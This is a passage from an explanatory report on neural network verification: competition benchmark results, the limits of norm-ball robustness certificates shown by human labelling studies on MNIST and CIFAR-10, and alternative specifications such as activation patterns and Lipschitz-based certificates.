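| YOLO | scenes with objects | 72 | 66 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 686 of 885 instances (78 per cent) on the six plain-ball benchmarks and 251 of 253 on the four that are not based on pixel balls. The proposers decide how wide the ranges are and which images to include, so this difference doesn't mean that properties not based on pixel balls are easier in general.

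### How the proposers choose images

The vision transformer benchmark shows how much this choice matters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it to encourage methods that can verify transformers, which are more complicated than the networks discussed so far. Its two networks have only two and three layers, because larger ones would be too hard to verify. They classify 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The radius is 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for anyone to notice.

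The team then removed every test image for which projected gradient descent found an adversarial example, using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. It also removed the images for which a basic form of bound propagation already proved robustness. It drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

Because of this filtering, the 123 proofs out of 200 do not measure the share of CIFAR-10 images at which the networks are robust. The filter removes the easiest proofs and the clearest failures. If the specification requires the dataset's label, it also removes every image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, about 40 per cent of the test set.

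The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that basic bound propagation can prove robust, but keep some with counterexamples (around 18 per cent for CIFAR-100) to catch unsound tools. As a result, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, found 68 counterexamples on these two benchmarks but proved no images robust.

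Filtering is sensible for comparing tools. Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid instances that every tool can solve or that none can, since neither kind separates good tools from bad ones. SuperSimple has a similar purpose. If it can solve nearly all the instances in a benchmark, as it did with 149 of 150 in a malware benchmark, that benchmark is of little use for comparing tools.

### Who won, and what they proved

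α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and solved 3,164 of its 3,373 instances. It had also won in 2021, 2022 and 2025. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, and PyRAT third with 1,814. A two-person team at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Vision transformers were the one image benchmark where another tool was far ahead. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, taking about a second each for the first 96. α,β-CROWN could not solve many of these in 100 seconds. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. Some suspicion is reasonable, because ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. The competition can't settle the question, because the filter had removed the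 images with known counterexamples. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools.

The scores show that verifiers have improved greatly. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a time limit of under two minutes per instance, including property 7, which Reluplex had failed to solve. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three more than 17 minutes.

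A counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so a high score does not mean that the networks did well. The traffic-sign benchmark is an extreme case. Its three networks have simplified weights that suit small devices, and two of them classify over 95 per cent of German test signs correctly. The proposers chose three images for each network and five radii for each image, from 1 to 15 on the scale of 0 to 255, which made 45 instances. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points by finding counterexamples for 36.

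Robustness proofs around images of German signs would not have revealed another weakness in the same networks either. The most accurate network correctly classifies 96 per cent of German signs but only 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test used only sign types found in both countries.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it gives the same output for every input but has more units whose state a verifier can't determine in advance. The new network is harder to verify, although it recognises images exactly as well as the old one.

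### The case for testing this way

In arguing for robustness, the organisers, Brix and colleagues, note that small changes to an input can arise by accident or through an attacker. They argue that engineers should rigorously analyse the effects of these changes before using a network where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect the competition to steer research, since problems that appear in it get attention. The competition's largest network grew from under a million parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, and later benchmarks added transformers and object detection.

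The second argument is a stronger defence of these benchmarks than the first. Faster and more general verifiers are useful whatever property they prove, and norm balls supply any number of problems of adjustable difficulty. But safety depends on how often a network fails in use, which a score on selected images cannot measure.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, proposed the "challenging certified training" benchmark, arguing that better training has little practical value if nobody can verify the result with a reasonable amount of computation. He trained six networks to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs. He built the benchmark from a mix of quick, slow and unsolved cases.

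His figures also show how a verifier's limits can affect a comparison between networks. Of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255, the narrower has a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent and the wider 60.3 per cent. But the verifier timed out on 6.6 per cent of images for the narrower network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 per cent, and the wider network would rank higher.

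Teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and people who entered tools proposed five of the six plain-ball benchmarks. Entrants have good reason to prefer problems that their tools can read and that show differences between the tools. Some also want to move beyond norm balls. The distribution-shift benchmark team writes that researchers have studied hand-made changes such as norm balls more than real-world changes, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the new specification language will bring in more complex properties.

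## A certified digit classifier and forty human judges, 2020: the true label can change inside the ball

The smallest radius in the competition's photograph benchmarks, 1/255, allows only changes that nobody can see. Researchers have used much larger radii for MNIST digits. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, which lets every pixel change by up to 40 per cent of the range from black to white.

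An answer that is correct for the original image may be wrong for the changed one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered images of digits within the certified radius and asked 40 people what they saw. The people often saw a different digit, but the network still gave its original answer, as the proof guaranteed.

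### Two ways to be wrong near an image

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example, both within distance ε of an image x that the network labels correctly.

- In a sensitivity-based example, the network's answer changes although the right label is supposed to stay the same: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- In an invariance-based example, the right label changes and the network's answer does not: t(x′) ≠ t(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The changed image must still show something people can label, so scrambling a digit beyond recognition does not count.

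A certificate rules out adversarial examples of the first kind. If the true label changes inside the ball, the certificate also guarantees that an example of the second kind exists there. In the two-pixel world, (0.4, 0.2) is an invariance-based example for the classifier certified around (0.6, 0.2).

An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), starts with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every image the same label. Such a classifier is robust at every radius but useless.

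The paper's second example is a classifier that tells whether a list of 500 numbers has an L2 length of 1 or 1.3. It measures the length from only 490 of the numbers, which is enough for almost perfect accuracy on test data. An attacker can take an input of length 1.3 and move some of its length into the ten ignored numbers, so that the classifier outputs 1. The attacker can also increase the ignored numbers in an input of length 1 until its length is 1.3, and the classifier will still output 1. The first attack never works on the short inputs and the second never works on the long ones, so a researcher who tried only one would miss the errors caused by the other.

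### Turning one digit into another

To find out how close a different digit lies, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that never consults the network under test. For L-infinity distance it works as follows:

1. Take a random test image, for example a 1, and choose target labels that resemble it, in this case 7 and 4.
2. Make many copies of the training images with those labels, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20 per cent and resized by up to 50 per cent.
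3. Find a copy that lies close to the test image.
4. Move each pixel of the test image towards that copy, by at most ε.

At ε = 0.4, a perturbation that makes a 1 look more like a 4 can brighten black pixels from 0 to 0.4, a dark grey, and dim white pixels from 1 to 0.6. A person may read the new grey strokes as ink and see a 4.

The program for L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, finds the nearest differently labelled copy and groups the pixels that differ into patches. It then tries each combination of patches and uses a generative network to pick the results that look most like a real digit. This step halves the number of changed pixels, because many of the differences between an 8 and a 3 don't affect which digit it is. The successful images changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

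One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

### What the judges saw

Each of the 40 judges labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two, so confusion about ordinary digits cannot explain the results for the altered ones.

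| Images | Limit on the change | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| Made by the program | L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
| Made by hand | L-infinity, 0.3 | 26% |
| Made by the program | L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| Made by hand | L-infinity, 0.4 | 88% |
| Made by the program | L0, about 26 pixels | 55% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted a label as changed when at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on the same new one. Some of the figures probably reflect a looser rule, under which the most popular answer only had to differ from the original. Jacobsen and colleagues also give 21 per cent for the program at 0.3, but write that the judges agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images, and on the original label for 74. For L0 they also give 55 per cent, but report agreement on a new label for 48 images. The looser rule makes the program look somewhat better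 than it was, though many labels changed under either rule.

The program's success rate is a poor guide to how often the true label can change inside a ball, because the program can fail even when a change is possible. At radius 0.4 it succeeded on 37 per cent of images, while a person using an image editor succeeded on 88 per cent. Fifty images is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the result suggests that most MNIST images can be turned into a different digit within that radius.

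### What the certified network answered

Tramèr and colleagues then ran Zhang's network on all 100 images that the program had made at radius 0.4. Its answer matched the original test label on 96 per cent of them, above its certified accuracy of 87 per cent. It matched the human label on 63 per cent, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 60 per cent. On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human label on only 12 per cent, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

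The proof is correct but concerns only the original label, so "87 per cent certified accuracy" does not mean that the classifier is right at least 87 per cent of the time under any change of up to 0.4.

At radius 0.4, a network trained without any defence agreed with the judges on 51 per cent of the images whose human label had changed. Zhang's network departed from the original label on only 4 of the 100 images, so it can have agreed with the judges on at most 4 of the 37 whose label changed, or 11 per cent.

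The next table shows the same pattern for two other networks built to resist L-infinity changes. One was trained on adversarial examples of size 0.3, and the other, Binary-ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. The last two columns give accuracy under ordinary attacks, counting the original label as correct.

| Network | Agrees with new human label, 0.3 | Agrees with new human label, 0.4 | Accuracy under attack, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, 0.4 |
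|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on attacks of size 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 92% | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 77% | 60% |

An attacker can make the undefended network fail on every image, so it is not an example of good vision. But the robust networks resist attacks partly by ignoring changes that people notice. The percentages in the first column come from few images. For example, 33 per cent is 7 images out of 21. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network got every L-infinity image wrong too. The comparison at 0.4, with 19 images out of 37, is more reliable.

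In a further experiment that supports this, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against attacks of increasing radius, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the label-changing images, and even radii below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training brought the networks closer to the human answers, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

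### Why 0.4 is possible and 0.5 is not

A network can be robust on all ten digits only if the radius is below 0.5. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, differs from any black-and-white image by exactly 0.5 at every pixel, so at radius 0.5 it lies in the ball around every one of them. A network that is robust at a 3 must label the grey image "3", so it cannot also be robust at an 8, which would require the label "8". If the ten digits are equally common, certified accuracy at this radius cannot exceed 10 per cent.

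The contradiction disappears at radii just below 0.5. At radius 0.4, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.4 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.6. The balls around two black-and-white images therefore never overlap if the images differ in even one pixel, regardless of which digits they show. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that exploits this by first rounding each pixel to black or white. It is robust to changes of nearly 0.5, and it loses little accuracy because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. But rounding can make an image that people read as a 4 identical to one that they read as a 1. A large certified radius on MNIST may therefore be due more to the dataset's nearly black-and-white pixels than to anything the network has learned about digits.

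Such a network scores so well on the test set because the set contains hardly any of the in-between images on which it fails. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, and this tidying creates shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues mention one, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in MNIST and presumably a very weak one elsewhere.

The paper makes this point precise with an artificial dataset. The true label is the sign of one number, x₁, which is always −0.5 or 0.5. A second number, x₂, is always −1 or 1. In the full data distribution, x₂ has the same sign as x₁ barely more than half the time, but in the tidied dataset the signs match 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that looks only at x₂ keeps its answer under any change smaller than 1, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.99 is about 99 per cent. But an attacker can flip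 the true label by changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5, and can therefore make the classifier wrong on every input.

### Distance and meaning

The underlying trouble is that pixel distance does not follow what images show. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the true labelling if every image is closer to all the images that share its label than to any image that does not:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever t(x₁) = t(x) and t(x₂) ≠ t(x).

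L-infinity distance fails this test in the two-pixel world, where the right answer is "yes" when a exceeds 0.5. The image (0.6, 0.9) has the same label as (0.6, 0.2) and is 0.7 away from it, whereas (0.5, 0.2) has a different label and is only 0.1 away. If the network must be robust around (0.6, 0.2) at a radius of 0.1 or more, it must be wrong at (0.5, 0.2). With a smaller radius, the certificate does not cover (0.6, 0.9), and the network may be wrong there.

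The same happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that is robust to every change of that size would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their proof shows that either one can be used to construct the other.

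An aligned distance for digits gives a perfect classifier, using ten correctly labelled reference images, one of each digit. The classifier gives each new image the label of the nearest reference image. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the reference 7 is closer than the other nine, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, in which two images are at distance 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

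Anyone who could write down the ideal distance would therefore no longer need the network. But the lemma concerns a distance that works across the whole space of images. A norm ball only requires that no image within ε of the centre has a different true label from the centre, and even a badly misaligned distance can satisfy that when ε is small.

### When certified accuracy is a lower bound

The theorem that Mangal and colleagues use to defend norm-ball certification, with certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, rests on that weaker condition. Accuracy under attack here means agreement with the true label of the changed image, which is the standard that Zhang's network failed. The theorem makes two assumptions:

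1. Any two images that can occur before the attack, and that have different true labels, are at least 2ε apart. Mangal and colleagues call this separability.
2. The true labelling is itself locally robust, with radius ε, at every image that can occur before the attack.

The proof takes one line. If the network labels x correctly and has a certificate there, then for any changed image x′ in the ball

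f(x′) = f(x) = t(x) = t(x′).

The first step holds because of the certificate, the second because the network was right about x, and the third because of assumption 2. Every image that counts towards certified accuracy therefore stays correctly labelled. (The theorem speaks of the whole population of images, whereas researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample, so the usual statistical margin of error applies.)

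The proof never uses assumption 1, which follows from assumption 2. If two images with different labels were less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them would lie in both balls and would need both labels. Assumption 1 does not imply assumption 2, because even when two dataset images are far apart, each may be close to an image that nobody collected and that has a different label. This matters because a computer can check separability on a dataset, but only people can check assumption 2.

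Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels in four datasets. The table also includes a figure for German traffic signs from *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). Half of each distance is the largest radius that separability allows for that dataset.

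| Dataset | Smallest distance between labels | Largest radius allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | about 27/255 |
| House numbers | 0.094 | about 12/255 |
| Photographs (part of ImageNet) | 0.180 | about 23/255 |
| Traffic signs | 0.07 | about 9/255 |

All five datasets pass at radii of 1/255 and 8/255. Yang and colleagues first removed a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from the house numbers and photographs. MNIST fails at 0.4 because the balls around its two closest differently labelled images overlap. Traffic signs fail at 15/255, the largest radius in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. The minimum distances between differently labelled images come from finite collections, and adding images can only reduce them.

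Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, because they can construct a classifier with both for separated data. Tramèr and colleagues call the conflict fundamental. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues judge an answer against the original image's label, while Tramèr and colleagues judge it against the changed image's label.

### Checking the labels themselves

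The MNIST experiment shows that one of the theorem's two assumptions can hold while the other fails. At radius 0.3 separability holds, because twice the radius (0.6) is less than the distance between classes (0.737), but the judges saw a different digit in 26 per cent of the handmade images.

Separability holds by a wide margin at 8/255, a standard radius for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether the original labels still fit the attacked images. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, which still mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images. The team counted an image as still fitting its original label if two of the four gave that label, or if one person gave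 it with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable object of another kind. The rest showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90 per cent on the whole attacked test set.

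Three judges from the research team are a weak panel, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that the judges misread some unaltered ones too. But a much lower count would still show that assumption 2 is false for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) adds two more cases at the same radius, from the related CIFAR-100 dataset. Most of a lecture audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of labels, and two pictures show only that such cases exist.

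The theorem can survive some exceptions in a weaker form. If q is the share of images whose true label can change inside the ball, the one-line proof still works for all the others, so

accuracy on the changed images ≥ certified accuracy − q.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, q is at least 7 per cent based on the 727 images. It could be higher, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at attacks that had fooled their network. A certified accuracy of 60 per cent would then guarantee at most 53 per cent. On MNIST at 0.4, q is about 88 per cent based on the handmade images, and subtracting that from 87 per cent leaves no guarantee. At 1/255, it is hard to see how a clear picture could change its label, so q should be close to zero.

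Another option is to correct the definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. This definition is right, but a verifier cannot use it without a formula that gives each image's true label.

The theorem also relies on a test set with known labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate alone does not show whether the answer is right, which becomes a serious problem when a deployed system certifies new images.

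### Attackers who ignore the ball

Even at a radius where the theorem holds, it protects only against an attacker who stays inside the ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for such an attacker in the real world, someone who would want to attack a product or service and would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They found no compelling example.

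People who illegally stream a boxing match try to get past software that recognises the broadcast, and they can crop the picture or film a television screen because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The usual example in the research literature is an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it is easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over, so a car has to handle a missing sign anyway.

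A small norm ball also excludes some changes that people overlook. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms.

Mangal and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers face no such limit. They also grant that it is too strong in another way, because setting every pixel requires complete control of the input. They still defend robustness as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses, because a network that calls a panda a gibbon after an invisible change must be relying on something other than the panda.

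This argument is good at small radii, but a perfect system should meet any minimal requirement. A classifier that always agreed with people would pass at a radius of 1/255 on clear photographs. On MNIST at 0.4, it would fail on most of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand, and engineers who insisted on that radius would reject the correct classifier in favour of a wrong one.

Mangal and colleagues also argue for other benefits of robustness, citing findings that networks tend to be more accurate on images where they are robust. They expect robust networks to rely more on the features that people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on four classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 to ImageNet photographs. These classifiers have no certificates, but they were among the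 best under attack. The researchers used BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures of a chosen kind of object, to search for images that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each of the 1,008 images received ten judgements.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average has to be 50 per cent however good the classifiers are, because exactly one of the two matches the person's choice on each image. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with a given person 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The search selected images on which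 robust networks disagree, so the gap between classifiers and people may well be smaller on ordinary photographs.

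## Images outside the dataset: how little the balls cover

Even if the right label never changed inside a certified ball, a proof would apply only to new images that fell inside one. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, examined how often this happens on MNIST. They call the usual approach "data as specification", because it defines correct behaviour entirely by a set of dataset images and a radius. They compare it to overfitting, in which a network does well on training images and badly on new ones.

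### Why the balls miss new images

One example is a handwritten 1 from the test set. The closest training image, also a 1, is at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294. But the network labels an image only 0.2 away from that training image as an 8. The certified radius around the training image must therefore be below 0.2, less than two fifths of the distance to the test image.

The counterexample is real, so a better verifier would not remove it. A better network would help only a little, because no network can be robust at a radius of 0.5 or more around images of two different digits.

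In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) went beyond this single example to the whole MNIST test set and found that balls of radius 0.2 contain none of its images.

Counterexamples lie closer than other images of the same digit because L-infinity distance is the largest change at any one pixel. If two people write nearly the same 1, but one stroke is a pixel further left, some pixel is white in one image and black in the other. The distance is then close to 1, although the images look alike. An attacker can keep the distance small by changing all 784 pixels slightly, each in the direction that favours the wrong label. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 can move the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. Moving a stroke might change 40 pixels by 1, which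 moves the score by at most about 2, and usually by less because some of the changes cancel out.

### Volume and test images

Coverage can also be measured by volume. All possible images of MNIST size form a cube with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and a volume of 1. In a ball of radius 0.1, each pixel has a range at most 0.2 wide, so the volume of the ball is at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. For balls around all 60,000 training images, the total is at most

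60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

The true figure is smaller still, because balls can overlap and because a black pixel can only get brighter, which halves its range.

Volume is a poor measure of whether the balls are large enough. An image picked at random from the cube looks like static, and nobody needs a digit classifier to handle static. The balls are already too large at radius 0.4, where a person with an image editor could turn most digits into other digits, yet they would still fill at most 6 × 10⁻⁷² of the cube.

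Coverage of test images is a fairer measure, because they resemble the images a digit classifier is supposed to handle. The balls around training images also cover few test images.

Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of test images, so it does not rely on balls around training images. It estimates how often the network is robust at new images, much as an ordinary test estimates accuracy. This is a sound use of a sample. But proofs were appealing because they cover inputs nobody has tried, and for new images this estimate is only statistical.

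### Patterns of active units as a specification

To cover new images, researchers need another way to describe a set of images, such as an image generator. Geng and colleagues described sets by which of the network's ReLU units the images activate. Two images of the digit 1 may be far apart in pixels and still activate mostly the same units.

A neural activation pattern consists of a set A of units that must be active and a set D of units that must be inactive. The remaining units are free. An image follows the pattern if all the units in A and D are in the required states. The specification for a label ℓ is then

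f(x) = ℓ for every image x that follows the pattern for ℓ.

To find the pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues choose a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, and then:

1. run every training image of that digit through the trained network and record which units are active;
2. put a unit in A if it is active for at least a share δ of the images;
3. put it in D if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ, and otherwise leave it free.

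An example with a six-unit network and ten training points from one class shows how lowering δ makes the activation pattern stricter. Three units are active for all ten points, two are inactive for all ten, and the remaining unit is active for two points and inactive for eight. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves that last unit free, so all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, the pattern requires the unit to be inactive, so the two points that activate it no longer follow the pattern.

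The same thing happens on the MNIST test set.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved that the network classifies as "1" every input in the pixel cube that follows the pattern for 1. They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Patterns make verification easier because Marabou doesn't need to split cases on a unit whose state the pattern fixes. The researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

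The proof for the digit 1 covers 959 of 1,135 test images, the 84 per cent that the paper reports for MNIST. This is a large improvement on zero, but the result does not extend to all ten digits. On a four-layer network, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99 but gets the label 4. The third column of the table therefore counts images that follow a pattern, whether or not anyone has proved that the pattern guarantees the label.

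With δ = 1, the pattern for 1 covers 99 per cent of the test images but no longer guarantees the label 1. Marabou found inputs within 0.2 of the example's training image that follow the pattern but get the labels 0, 2, 8 and 9.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with balls of radius 0.12, and with δ = 0.9 they verified three of seven images. For each image they ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels.

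### Smaller patterns, wider coverage

Many units in a pattern may be unnecessary for the proof, so the basic method in the 2024 follow-up frees one unit at a time and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the unit stays free. Otherwise, it goes back into the pattern. On a network with 1,024 units and δ = 0.99, this produced the following changes.

| Digit | Units fixed, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
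|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

Each digit took more than 700 runs of the verifier. A variant that frees random groups of units needed about 30 runs and covered 93 or 94 per cent of the test images. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the original method covers 70 per cent of the 1s here but 84 per cent in the earlier paper, with the same δ.

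Geng and colleagues also mapped the head-on encounters for which ACAS Xu should advise "weak left". Volume is a reasonable measure here because every point on the map is a possible encounter. Balls around three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of the region, and a pattern from the same three points covered 10.6 per cent. A pattern from the whole region covered 26.4 per cent, and removing unnecessary units from it raised this to 32.4 per cent.

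### A definition taken from the network under test

Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. But the pattern comes from the same network it would be used to check. A different network would give a different definition, and if the network has learned a mistake, the pattern can contain it too.

The two-pixel classifier gives an extreme case. Suppose a single ReLU unit computes 3a − b − 0.5 and the network answers "yes" when the unit is active. The pattern "this unit is active" guarantees the answer "yes", and the proof is immediate. The pattern covers every image whose right answer is "yes", and no image can follow both it and the pattern for "no". It passes all the tests above even though the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images that follow it, because it only restates the network's own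 rule.

A verified pattern therefore gives no evidence of correctness unless someone compares it with labels from another source. Geng and colleagues compared theirs with the test labels and found that, at δ = 0.99, none of the 8,865 test images of other digits follow the pattern for 1. This is good evidence that the pattern picks out 1s among MNIST images, but it comes from a sample, as an ordinary accuracy measurement does. Inputs that don't look like anything can also follow a pattern, and the proof covers them too.

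Some test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues argue that these images are mislabelled, and show one labelled 7 that looks like a 1. They may well be right about many of these images, but they are relying on their own judgement.

Patterns may be more useful as an alarm. A system could pass any image that follows no pattern to a person. The follow-up tried this on VGG-19, a network for ImageNet photographs that is too large for its patterns to be verified. The patterns rejected every adversarial example in the experiment, but these came from standard attacks, which try to change the label and don't try to imitate a pattern. On average, a pattern also covered only about 40 per cent of its class's training images, so the alarm would go off for most ordinary photographs.

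### A certificate for each new image

Another way around the coverage problem is to compute a certificate for each image when it arrives, so that every image is the centre of its own ball. Complete verifiers are too slow for this on networks of a useful size, but Brau and colleagues describe networks that supply a certificate in a single run.

The method depends on the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how strongly the network can amplify a change. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L × d. In L2 distance, the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by at most √2 × L × d, which happens when the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

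(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and scores of 1.9 and 1.2, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49.

For an ordinary network, L is unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, which makes the certificates too small to be useful. Designers therefore usually build layers whose constant is at most 1 and train the network to produce large gaps between scores. Standard transformers are a problem because their attention layers have no finite constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of the older convolutional networks.

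These certificates solve the coverage problem but don't establish that the classification is correct. Images that arrive in use have no labels, unlike test images, so nobody can identify the misclassified ones and exclude them. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require the right answer to be available when the image arrives, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

Cullen and colleagues apply this point to security. A certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest change of label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the nearest change of label may restore the right answer. In the two-pixel world, the classifier wrongly answers "yes" at (0.4, 0.2) and has a certificate there for every radius below 0.125, and the nearest images where it answers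 differently are ones it gets right.

A certificate can still rule out some attacks. If the attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε, the original must lie inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. This argument depends on a known limit on how far the attacker can move the image, and real attackers seldom respect such limits.

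The limit must also use the right kind of distance. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image contains images up to 2.8 away in L2 distance, but excludes an image with one pixel changed by 0.2, which is only 0.2 away. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who can see them, because they mark regions where a search would be pointless.

They conclude that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, since people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protection. They accept the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. It is unclear how large this risk is, and they call for research on what users expect from certificates.

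### How much the radii vary

Cullen and colleagues also complain that a radius means little to a user without context. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) provide some for MNIST in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They tested 12 widely used networks, none trained to resist attacks, on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each image a network classified correctly, they searched in steps of 0.002 for the largest radius at which a verifier could still prove robustness. They obtained 2,301 radii. Time or memory limits made the result less precise in 2.6 per cent of cases.

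The radii vary widely between images, up to about 0.2, so comparing networks at a single radius can mislead. At radius 0.012, one network was robust on 100 per cent of the training images it classified correctly, compared with 93 per cent for another. At radius 0.04, the first network was robust on 49 per cent and the second on 66 per cent.

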